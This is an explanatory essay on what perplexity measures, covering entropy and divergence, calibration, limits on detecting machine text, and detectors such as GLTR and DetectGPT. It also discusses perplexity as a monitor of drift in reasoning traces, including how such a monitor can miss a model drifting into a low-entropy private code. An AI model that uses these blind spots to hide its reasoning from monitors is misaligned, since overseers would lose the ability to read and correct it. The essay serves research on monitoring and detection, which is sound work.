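# Why machine-written text scores lower perplexity than human prose, and what the score measures in reasoning traces

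## How perplexity is computed and why it is applied to reasoning traces

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The higher the probabilities it gave to the words that actually follow, the lower the text's perplexity. Engineers first used perplexity to compare models on the same text, since a better model predicts ordinary writing better. It can also be used to compare different texts with one fixed model, and this has made it a tool for guessing whether a person or a machine wrote something. More recently, researchers have begun to apply it to reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working on a problem before it answers, as a possible sign of whether a trace is still in ordinary language.

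### Tokens, surprisal and the formula

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. For example, a model may treat "dog" as one token and split "unreadable" into "un", "read" and "able". At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its fixed vocabulary, given all the tokens that came before. The surprisal of the token that appears is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, surprisal is measured in nats, and a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.91.

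Log-perplexity is the average surprisal per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. For a text of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithmic form of perplexity in its detector for machine-written text, while other papers report the exponential form. Both forms rank texts in the same order.

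Take the sentence "The dog barked loudly", and suppose that a model gives its four tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| dog | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| barked | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| loudly | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The surprisals add up to 6.91 (before rounding), the average is 1.73, and the exponential of 1.73 is a perplexity of about 5.6. The model's average uncertainty at each step was roughly that of a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens. If "quarterly", with a probability of 0.0004, replaces "loudly", the last surprisal becomes 7.82, the average 3.45 and the perplexity 31.6, so one odd word in four multiplies the score by more than five. In a text of a thousand tokens with the same starting average, the same substitution would raise the perplexity by less than one per cent, so a long trace can contain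 a few very strange words and still have an unremarkable score.

### What a score depends on

Perplexity is computed from a scoring model's probabilities, so a different model will give the same text a different score. Part of the difference can come from tokenization, since two models may split the text into different tokens, and their per-token averages are then taken over different units.

Perplexity also depends on the context the model is given. Hans and colleagues note that "4, 5, 6" has very low perplexity after the prompt "1, 2, 3." They also describe a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote when asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The paragraph is unsurprising given the request, but a detector usually has only the paragraph. Without the request, it scored 2.20 under their Falcon scoring model, well above the average for both human and machine text. Reasoning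 traces present the same difficulty because they constantly refer to the problem they are trying to solve. A trace that opens with "the second train leaves at 4:15" is routine after a question about trains but peculiar without one. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) include the problem in the context before they score a solution.

They also take the exponential of each solution's log-perplexity and then average the results, which gives a different number from the exponential of the overall average. For two traces with log-perplexities of 1 and 3, their method gives 11.4 and the other gives 7.4. Their method gives more weight to the worst-predicted traces. Perplexities from papers that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

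### Generating text, and two kinds of model

A language model can also generate text from the probabilities used to compute perplexity, and the decoding rule determines how each token is picked. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a random draw. At a temperature of 0.5, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable, while temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, so it allows many candidates where the model is uncertain and few where one token dominates. Greedy decoding, low temperatures and tight cut-offs all favor tokens to which the generating model gives high probability, which is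 enough by itself to lower the perplexity of machine text.

The score also depends on how much training the scoring model has had. A base model has learned only to continue text from a very large collection, most of it written by humans. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to respond to requests, using example dialogues and often ratings of its answers. The difference was clear when Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, gave school arithmetic questions to three small base models. After answering, the models kept generating new questions, solutions and answers until they reached the length limit, because such text is usually followed by more of the same.

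A base model seems the better scorer for judging whether a trace is in ordinary language, since further training shifts probability towards the style of an assistant. However, in work on reinforcement learning, "base model" often means whatever model the training started from, which may already be instruction-tuned. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the three starting models that Nguyen and colleagues used, is an example.

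### Why the wording of a trace can drift

Reasoning models learn to write long traces largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which many papers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and the training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that earned a reward. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sullivan and Koller write the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$ as a sum over every trace $z$ it might produce on the way:

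$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

The expected reward depends only on this sum. A model that reasons in plain English and a model that reasons in private shorthand earn the same reward if they reach the right answer equally often. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a model learns to reproduce complete example solutions, so every token of the example trace counts towards the objective. Sullivan and Koller use this difference to prove that a model can drift only a limited distance from human language under supervised fine-tuning, but can drift without limit under outcome reward.

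The proof is about what outcome reward permits. As they acknowledge, it does not show that the reward causes drift, and other research suggests that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model. Their version of the training also omits the penalty for moving away from that model, which Nguyen and colleagues include in their description of common methods.

Some reasoning traces do contain odd wording, though. Jose (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces but still gave coherent final answers. Traces from Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. One much-discussed fragment from OpenAI's o3 reads "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the discussion thread *The unintelligibility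 is ours*, one participant attributes such language to the lack of incentive to keep a humanlike style, while others suspect an accident of one company's training, since models from most other laboratories write far plainer traces. The dispute is still open, partly because companies seldom disclose what training pressure they have applied to the traces.

People who want to know whether a model is planning something harmful can read its trace, if the trace is readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn that changes to rewards or model architecture could take this opportunity away, and they recommend that developers measure monitorability before deployment. Nobody can read every trace from a training run, and a single check at the end may miss when something changed. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning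 Models* (2026) reports that different faults appear at different rates across training checkpoints, and recommends tracking metrics that take little compute throughout training.

### The proposed measure

Perplexity is an obvious candidate for monitoring reasoning traces because it needs no human raters and gives a continuous number from one pass over the text. The procedure is to freeze a scoring model, collect traces from the model in training at regular intervals, and compute their average perplexity. Under the proposed interpretation, a rise in the average indicates drift away from natural language.

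Researchers used versions of perplexity before reasoning models existed. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one program translate French into English and a second translate that English into German, and rewarded the first only for the quality of the German. On BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, the German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The surprisal of the English under a separate language model also rose. Adding such a model's log-likelihood, which they called a measure of "Englishness", to the reward reversed much of the loss, by an amount that depended on the model's training data. The English recovered to 21.63 with a model trained on WikiText103, a general-purpose corpus, and to 25.05 with one trained on image captions, the kind of text used in the experiment.

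A year later Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, scored messages between programs by their log probability under a fixed pretrained model, to gauge fluency and grammar. Ordinary generated captions averaged about −8.7. They then trained the captioning model further, rewarding it when a second program picked the right picture from its message, with no penalty for moving away from its original language. The average fell to −442, and one message began "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way. These scores are totals for whole messages, so length contributes to the gap, but the much lower score did go to output that any reader would recognize as faulty.

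The idea is less developed for reasoning traces. Nguyen and colleagues come closest. They use the starting model to score solutions from successive training checkpoints, but they do this to find out whether training narrows the range of solutions, and they make no claim about naturalness. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* reports small training experiments in which models began inserting words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" into their arithmetic when the sampling temperature during training was as high as 1.5. The experimenters had another language model rate readability, and mentioned the base model's perplexity only as a possible subject for future analysis.

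Sullivan and Koller define drift as the distance between a model's output and the true distribution of human language. They note that this distribution is intractable to compute, so any practical measure needs a stand-in for it. Their definition also runs in the opposite direction from the perplexity measure. It uses the probabilities that the trained model gives to human text, whereas the perplexity measure uses the probabilities that the scorer gives to the trained model's text. A model that produced only a handful of stock English sentences would have drifted very far by their definition but could still have very low perplexity.

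### Natural, legible, or like the model

Research on detecting machine text raises a larger difficulty, because text from models usually has lower perplexity than text from people. Hans and colleagues regard this as expected, since training minimises log-perplexity and a model is likely to give its own output a low score. Perplexity therefore does not measure distance from human language, because human writing would then score lowest. A low score on a trace cannot simply mean "more human", and a rise during training could in principle be a move towards human writing or into gibberish.

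Perplexity directly measures only model-likeness, which is how closely a text matches what the scoring model would be likely to write. Much of the confusion about perplexity comes from treating model-likeness as the same property as naturalness or legibility. Naturalness is how far competent readers judge a text to be ordinary, fluent human language, and legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning in a trace. Both depend on readers, so a claim that perplexity tracks either one needs evidence from readers.

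Legibility has no single agreed measure. Emmons and colleagues grade it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the prompt's, to 4, for a trace that is easy to follow throughout. A trace can score 4 even if it is long or its reasoning is confused or wrong. The same researchers separately grade whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) marks traces down for length, repetition and changes of direction, and also tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue the reasoning from a partial trace.

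Fluency and legibility do not always occur together. A mathematician may find a page of algebra legible, though nobody would call it ordinary prose. Lee and colleagues illustrate the reverse with a made-up case in which the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion" and the program sends a sentence about democracy being a political system. The sentence is good English and probable under any language model, but useless to the recipient. Lazaridou and colleagues found a subtler version in an experiment where the programs could send only captions that people had written. One program chose a caption to identify one of two pictures, and a second program, trained alongside it, picked the right picture 96% of the time, compared with 88% for human listeners. A fluency score would not have detected the problem with one of the messages, "Mike has a hat". It was true of both pictures, so the human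 had to guess, while the two programs had come to share some further meaning.

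## What the score adds up to in theory

A text can have low perplexity for two reasons. Its author may be predictable, so that anyone who knew the author's habits could usually guess the next word, or the author's habits may be close to those of the scoring model. Information theory gives an exact formula for how these two factors combine, which explains why machine text usually scores lower than human text and why the gap sometimes disappears or reverses.

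### Entropy plus divergence

Take one position in a text. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the source writes token $x$ there, and $q(x)$ the probability that the scoring model gives to the same token. The surprisal of $x$ is $-\log q(x)$, and $x$ turns up with probability $p(x)$, so the expected surprisal is the sum of $-p(x)\log q(x)$ over all tokens. This quantity is the cross-entropy of $p$ and $q$. Since $-\log q(x)$ equals $-\log p(x)$ plus $\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, the sum splits into two parts:

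$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the average surprisal of the source's text under the source's own probabilities, $p$. It would remain even if the scorer's probabilities, $q$, matched the source's exactly. The KL divergence is the extra average surprisal from scoring with $q$ instead of $p$. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the expected number of extra bits needed to store text from $p$ with a code designed for $q$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping $p$ and $q$ also changes its value, which matters when the divergence is part of a training objective.

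Averaging over all positions gives the expected log-perplexity of a whole text, as long as the source also wrote the context at each position. For a long text, the actual score is close to this expectation. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) starts with the simple case where the source draws every token independently. The score then converges to the cross-entropy, with fluctuations that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a text of $N$ tokens. In real models, each token depends on the tokens before it, so the standard theorems for independent draws do not apply. Radvand and colleagues instead write the deviation as an average of errors that each have an expected value of zero given the text so far. They prove that the chance of a deviation of any given size falls exponentially with length.

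Both parts of the score, the entropy and the divergence, can be computed when the source is a model whose probabilities are available. This includes a model in training. Its log-perplexity on its own traces estimates the entropy, and subtracting that from the frozen scorer's log-perplexity on the same traces leaves the divergence. This is impossible for a human source, because nobody has the probabilities with which people choose words. A trained model's loss on human text gives only an upper bound on the entropy of the language, as Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*.

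*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) applies the identity token by token to a pair of models, one standing for the source and the other for the scorer. Cross-entropy generally fell when the machine text had been prompted by an instruction hidden from the detector. Most of the fall came from a smaller divergence on the CNN/DailyMail news articles and WikiText, but mainly from lower entropy on the question-answering collections SQuAD and ELI5. A detector that used only the total cross-entropy would not have picked up this difference.

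### A language of three words

A made-up language with three words shows how the parts of the score trade off. The scorer gives the words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every position, regardless of context, so their surprisals are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 nats. Six sources produce long texts in this language. Three are the scorer sampling from these probabilities unchanged, sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and always choosing the most probable word. The other three are an ordinary human writer, a highly formulaic one, and pure noise.

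| Source | Probabilities of the three words | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence from the scorer (nats) | Log-perplexity (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer, greedy choice | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 1.67 |
| Formulaic human | 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.602 | 1.83 |
| Scorer at temperature 0.5 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.594 | 0.091 | 0.685 | 1.98 |
| Scorer sampling from itself | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.898 | 0 | 0.898 | 2.45 |
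| Ordinary human | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.030 | 0.047 | 1.077 | 2.94 |
| Uniform noise | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 0.241 | 1.339 | 3.82 |

Ordinary human text scores between the model's own text and noise, so a rise in perplexity from the model's level can be a move towards human prose or towards noise. Formulaic human text scores lower than anything the model writes, except when the model always picks the most likely next token. A contract or a recipe can look more machine-made than machine text because its author has few choices to make.

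Perplexity is also a poor measure of a source's distance from the scorer. The ordinary human is the closest of the five sources that differ from the scorer's own distribution, with a divergence of 0.047, but has the second-highest perplexity. Greedy choice is the furthest and has the lowest perplexity. The formulaic writer and the noise are almost equally far from the scorer, yet their perplexities are 1.83 and 3.82.

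The sources in this table rank the same by perplexity as by entropy only because of which ones I chose to list. A source that writes only the third word would break the pattern. It is perfectly predictable, so its entropy is zero, but its divergence is 2.30 nats and its perplexity is 10. A model that settled into a rigid private code during training would likewise have low entropy but high perplexity under a frozen scorer that had not been trained on the code.

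Finally, two different sources can have the same score. A writer who uses the three words with probabilities 0.68, 0.17 and 0.15 has a perplexity of 2.45, the same as the scorer's own text, despite using the rarest word 50% more often. The writer's divergence from the scorer is 0.049, about the same as the ordinary human's, but the writer's lower entropy offsets this in the score.

### Typical text and the most probable text

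Greedy choice, which picks the scorer's most probable token at every step, scores far below the scorer's own samples because the most probable text is not typical. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which has an average surprisal of 0.51 nats a flip. Typical sequences contain about 60 heads, and a sequence with exactly 60 averages 0.67 nats a flip, which is the coin's entropy.

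The all-heads sequence is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. Someone who flips the coin 100 times will get exactly 60 heads about 8% of the time and between 50 and 70 heads about 97% of the time, but in practice will never get 100. Nearly all the probability lies with sequences whose surprisal per flip is close to the entropy, and information theorists call these sequences typical.

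Language models behave in the same way. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) compares a model's log-perplexity on a text with its empirical entropy, the average uncertainty of the model's predictions along that text. When GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B each scored long texts they had generated by sampling from their 100 most probable tokens, the log-perplexity always stayed within two standard deviations of the empirical entropy. But a long text by ChatGPT o1 Pro scored several standard deviations above the empirical entropy under Llama 3.1 8B, so even fluent machine text can be atypical for another model.

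Human text has some of this property too. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) measured the difference between the surprisal of each human-written word and the surprisal the model expected at that point, and found that the differences clustered around zero. Several popular decoding methods produced strings with much higher probability and therefore much lower surprisal. The paper concludes that natural-sounding language should carry about the expected amount of information at each word, and proposes a decoding rule based on that idea. The measurement supports the idea only on average, and a text can match the expected surprisal and still be nonsense.

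The scorer gives high probability to a text with a very low score, but a model that samples freely would almost never write that text. Text typical of the model's output scores near the model's entropy, so a score well below or well above that level suggests that a text is unlike what the model ordinarily writes.

### Calibration

In the three-word language, the scorer's own text scored 2.45 and the ordinary human's 2.94, a gap that appeared even without a lower temperature. The gap depends on the numbers in the example and would vanish if the scorer were entropy calibrated, meaning that its average surprisal on its own text equals its average surprisal on human text.

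A calibrated scorer does not have to match human writers exactly. Adjusting one number, the temperature, is enough. Raise every probability to the power $\beta$, which is one divided by the temperature, and rescale by a constant $Z_\beta$ so that the results add up to one. The expected surprisal of human text under the adjusted scorer $q_\beta$ is then

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q] + \log Z_\beta$$

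At the value of $\beta$ that makes this smallest, its derivative is zero, and the derivative is zero exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[-\log q] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\beta}[-\log q]$$

Multiplying both sides by $\beta$ and adding $\log Z_\beta$ shows that human text and the adjusted scorer's own text now have the same expected score. In the example, the best temperature is about 1.9, and both texts score 2.81, even though the adjusted scorer still differs a little from the human writer. If the scorer then samples at half its new temperature, its text scores 2.53, which is again lower than the human text.

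Braverman and colleagues proved this result for whole texts. Their version cannot be used directly because $Z_\beta$ is a sum over every possible text of a given length. A more practical version takes the same derivative one token at a time, along texts that people wrote. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses this step in one of its proofs. If no change of temperature would improve a model's predictions of human text, then after contexts that people wrote, the human's next token and the model's sampled next token have the same average surprisal.

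Base models are likely to come close to this condition, because multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature, and training adjusts those weights to lower the loss. This argument doesn't prove that any real model meets the condition, and it holds only for text like the training data. If it is right, a base model sampling at a temperature of 1 will show little gap on human contexts, and the much larger gaps that detectors exploit must mostly have other causes.

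The guarantee also stops at human contexts. When a model generates a long text, it conditions each token on its own earlier output. Braverman and colleagues showed that a small KL divergence from human language does not prevent trouble here. If the average divergence per token is $\varepsilon$, the model's entropy over $T$ generated tokens can still differ from its loss on human text by up to

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

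per token, where $M$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a divergence of around $1/T$, which would be an accurate model, this limit is larger than $\log M$, the greatest entropy possible, so the bound rules out nothing. They also showed that this worst case cannot be improved.

In practice, text sampled freely from a base model tends to become less predictable as it goes on, and it can become less predictable to the model than human text. For GPT-2, Braverman and colleagues reported a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, while the entropy of its long generations, expressed on the same scale, was 61.2. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in base models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of human context from Wikipedia articles, stories or programming solutions, then sampled up to 1,024 further tokens at a temperature of 1, for 5,000 examples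 per dataset. The entropy rose above the loss on human text, and the difference grew with length.

Their explanation is that a model must give some probability to a great many rare tokens. Eventually it samples one that was barely covered in its training, and the odd context makes its next predictions worse. A larger model has been trained on more rare tokens, but human vocabulary has such a long tail that there are always others. On the two collections of ordinary text, the error scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. On programming solutions, where rare tokens matter less, the exponent was about −0.3.

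So the familiar gap, with machine text below human text, needs some other cause. Three candidates have very different standing.

Sharper decoding is the best-established explanation for the lower scores. For any fixed context, lowering the temperature reduces the expected surprisal under the original probabilities unless the candidate tokens are all equally probable, because the rate of the reduction is the variance of the surprisal. Cao and colleagues also observed this reduction over whole generations when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in steps. The adjusted model's loss on human text rose at the same time, which widened the gap between the scores of human and machine text.

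In their experiments, instruction tuning similarly reduced entropy and raised the loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up with entropy that was too low. This doesn't follow from any theorem, and the size of the effect varied between model families. The researchers did not control how each company had tuned its models.

It is much less certain that generated text becomes more predictable as it grows. Conventional or repetitive text would make the next part easier to predict, so the score would keep falling. Some generations do behave this way. Cao and colleagues print a low-entropy sample that is a long numbered list of tropical storms, and they describe such samples as either repetitive or copied from the training data. But at a temperature of 1, the average drift was upward. Downward drift may well be common at low temperatures or after tuning, where the model seldom samples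 a rare token that derails the text, but neither the proofs nor these measurements establish it.

### Limits on detection

If a model reproduced the distribution of human writing exactly, the KL divergence would be zero, human and machine text would have the same expected score, and no test could tell them apart. The case where the distributions are close but not equal is harder to analyze.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, answered it with the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, such as "the text contains the word *delve*". It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more suspicious than a random human text,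 with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. For any detector,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between machine and human text. In the three-word language, the scorer and the ordinary human are 0.1 apart, so no detector that sees a single word can do better than 0.595.

The theorem holds for any two distributions, including one person's writing and the output of a model trained to imitate that person. The claim that detection will get harder as models improve also assumes that better models produce text closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two experiments in support. In the first, small neural networks learned an artificial language of three-token texts, for which the distance can be computed exactly, and the larger networks came closer to it. In the second, they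 sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups in GPT-2's output with those in web text. The estimated distance was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2.

Neither experiment tested a system close to a modern assistant. Merging a vocabulary into five groups discards most of the differences between two texts, so it can make the distance look smaller but never larger. The assumption is also about the text that a system actually produces. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes a model more useful while raising its loss on human text. A more capable system can therefore be further from human writing than the base model it came from. Hans and colleagues take the success of their detector as evidence that current models still imitate human writing imperfectly.

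Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object to applying it to a single text. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can collect many posts. If all of them come from the same source, the total variation distance between human and machine collections grows with the number of posts and approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance requires about four times as many samples. Detection is therefore possible in principle whenever the distributions differ at all. Related samples add less information than independent ones, and a second theorem accounts for the extra samples needed.

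In the three-word language, the best detector is barely better than guessing when it sees one word. With 500 independent words, its rate of false accusations and its rate of missed machine texts add up to less than half of one per cent. On real text, Chakraborty and colleagues found that giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls Sadasivan and colleagues' earlier conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out both the number and the length of the texts. The two theorems are compatible because they cover different situations. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem applies to a teacher with one short essay, and Chakraborty and colleagues' applies to a laboratory that samples thousands of traces from a known training run.

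*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) connects the limits of detection to perplexity. Suppose a detector must keep its rate of false accusations below a fixed level. For independent tokens, its chance of missing a machine text of $n$ tokens then falls roughly as $\exp(-n\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q))$, where $p$ is human text and $q$ is the model. The same divergence appears in the expected score of human text. Since the entropy of human text is fixed, a model with a lower perplexity on human text is harder to detect.

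This limit applies to the best possible detector, which compares the text's probability under the model with its probability under the human distribution. A perplexity threshold uses only the first probability, so it can fail where the best detector succeeds. For example, given five hundred words, the best detector could distinguish the writer with probabilities 0.68, 0.17 and 0.15 from the scorer, with a combined error below 0.2%, yet the two have practically the same perplexity at any length. Matching the best detector would require the probabilities with which people write, but these are unknown for real languages.

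## Detection experiments: GLTR, DetectGPT and Binoculars

Most of the evidence on how human and machine perplexities differ in practice comes from detectors of machine text. Many of these detectors are zero-shot, meaning they use an ordinary language model that was not trained to tell human and machine text apart. The simplest one computes a text's perplexity and flags the text if it falls below a threshold. Later detectors try to correct this rule's errors, and the corrections that work show what affects perplexity besides whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

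### Spam in 2008, when the sign was reversed

Low perplexity has not always been a sign of machine-written text. In the 2000s, spammers filled web pages with the output of Markov models, which choose each word based only on the one, two or three words before it. One such page had a sentence beginning "The necklace tree is being buttonholed to play cellos". *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring* (Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon, 2008) describes a filter for these pages based on the assumption that fake text has higher perplexity than real text. The filter's scoring models were the same type as the generators and estimated the probability of a word from counts of short word sequences.

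The filter worked only when the generator was simpler than the scorer. Lavergne and colleagues tested a scorer that used three-word sequences on texts of 2,000 words. They reported the filter's F-measure, which averages the share of flagged texts that were fake and the share of fake texts that it flagged. A perfect filter scores 1. Against a generator that used word pairs, the filter scored 0.95 on articles from *Le Monde*, 0.88 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.83 on Wikipedia. Against a generator that also used three-word sequences, it scored 0.39, 0.25 and 0.20. A scorer that used four-word sequences did little better.

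Their second method looked for places where a distant word should have affected the next one. Almost any word can follow "and", but the word after "bed and" is nearly always "breakfast", so "bed and the" is a strong sign of forgery. They scored each sequence by how much the prediction changed when they dropped the earliest word from the context, using a quantity based on the KL divergence. With four-word sequences, this raised the F-measure against the three-word generator to between 0.85 and 0.88. The method did much worse than plain perplexity on real text with spam keywords mixed in.

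Eleven years later, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, noted that their findings were the opposite of these and attributed the change to better language models. They are right about the direction, but they loosely call the earlier measure "prediction entropy", when one method used perplexity and the other a divergence. The two parts of the perplexity score, entropy and divergence, explain the reversal. A Markov model ignores everything more than a few words back, so its text is full of combinations that a better scorer finds improbable, and the divergence is large. A neural model's text diverges much less from a neural scorer, and cautious decoding also lowers its entropy.

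### GLTR and the rank of each word

GLTR is a visual tool that colors each word of a text by how highly a scoring model ranked it. Gehrmann and colleagues assumed that generation systems have to choose mostly from the model's top predictions to sound fluent. For each word, the tool computes the probability the scorer gave it, its rank among the scorer's predictions at that point, and the entropy of those predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Words ranked in the top 10 appear in green, the rest of the top 100 in yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 in red, and all others in purple.

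The public version of GLTR had two scorers: a small GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and BERT, a model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. When the small GPT-2 scored a story about unicorns written by a GPT-2 more than ten times its size, very few words were red and none were purple. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had far more red and purple words.

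Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine sources were GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 limited to its 40 most probable tokens, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for generating reports on local sport and elections. The human sources were children's books, the *New York Times*, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*. They fitted simple classifiers on two human and two machine sources and tested them on the remaining source of each kind, repeating this for the different combinations.

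A classifier that used only the number of words in each color band reached an AUC (AUROC) of 0.87 with GPT-2 as the scorer. One that used only the average probability of the words reached 0.71, and one that used only which words appeared in the text, without any language model, reached 0.63. The average-probability classifier's results also varied more, with a spread of ±0.25 against ±0.07 for the color bands, so it may have done no better than guessing on some pairs of sources.

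GLTR's figure of 0.71 comes from averaging word probabilities, so it is not quite a test of perplexity, which averages their logarithms. A word with probability 0.0001 barely changes an average of probabilities, but it adds 9.2 nats to a sum of surprisals. People differ from machines mainly in how often they use such unlikely words, so averaging plain probabilities discards much of the signal that the color bands keep.

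Human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as machine texts, or 1.67 times as often with BERT as the scorer. People also chose such words at points where the scorer gave nearly all the probability to something else. Sampling methods rarely produce those words because so little probability is left for them. This was an early sign that a detector should compare a word's surprisal with the model's expected surprisal at that point, instead of using the surprisal alone.

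Gehrmann and colleagues also tested whether the colors helped people. Thirty-five students in a university course on language processing judged five texts without the colors, had a brief tutorial, and then judged five more with the colors. They had 90 seconds for each text or set of five. Their accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Without the colors, they accepted 68.6% of Heliograf's reports as real, against 51.4% of GPT-2's texts. Practice and the tutorial may account for part of the gain, because no group took the second round without the colors.

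### DetectGPT and the text's own rewrites

GLTR's color bands still depend on the subject, so an article full of rare names contains many red and purple words whoever wrote it. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by comparing each text with slightly altered versions of itself. They hypothesized that small rewrites of a model's text usually have lower probability under that model than the original, while rewrites of human text may have higher or lower probability.

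The procedure has four steps. DetectGPT hides random two-word spans until it has masked 15% of the words. T5, a model trained to fill gaps, then supplies new words for the spans, and DetectGPT repeats this to obtain about 100 rewrites. The scoring model computes the log probability of the original and of every rewrite. Finally, the detector takes the difference between the original and the average rewrite. With $q$ for the scoring model, as before, and $\tilde{x}$ for a rewrite of the text $x$, this perturbation discrepancy is

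$$d(x) = \log q(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\log q(\tilde{x})\right]$$

Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the rewrites' scores improved the AUROC by about 0.02, so the published detector does that too.

This example uses invented numbers to show why the comparison helps. The scores are log-perplexities in nats per token, so subtracting the original's score from the rewrites' score gives the discrepancy per token.

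| Text | Log-perplexity | Average of its rewrites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, ordinary subject | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Human, ordinary subject | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Machine, unusual subject | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

A perplexity threshold of 2.3 correctly labels the first text machine-written and the second human, but it wrongly labels the third human. The third text's unusual subject raises the perplexity of its rewrites too, so the subtraction removes that effect. On real data, Mitchell and colleagues found that a single threshold on the difference, slightly below 0.1, generally separated human from machine text across four kinds of writing.

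They interpret the discrepancy as curvature. Imagine the log probability as the height $f$ of a landscape in which nearby points are texts with similar meanings. If $z$ is a small random step, as likely in one direction as in its opposite, then

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(x+z)\right] \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

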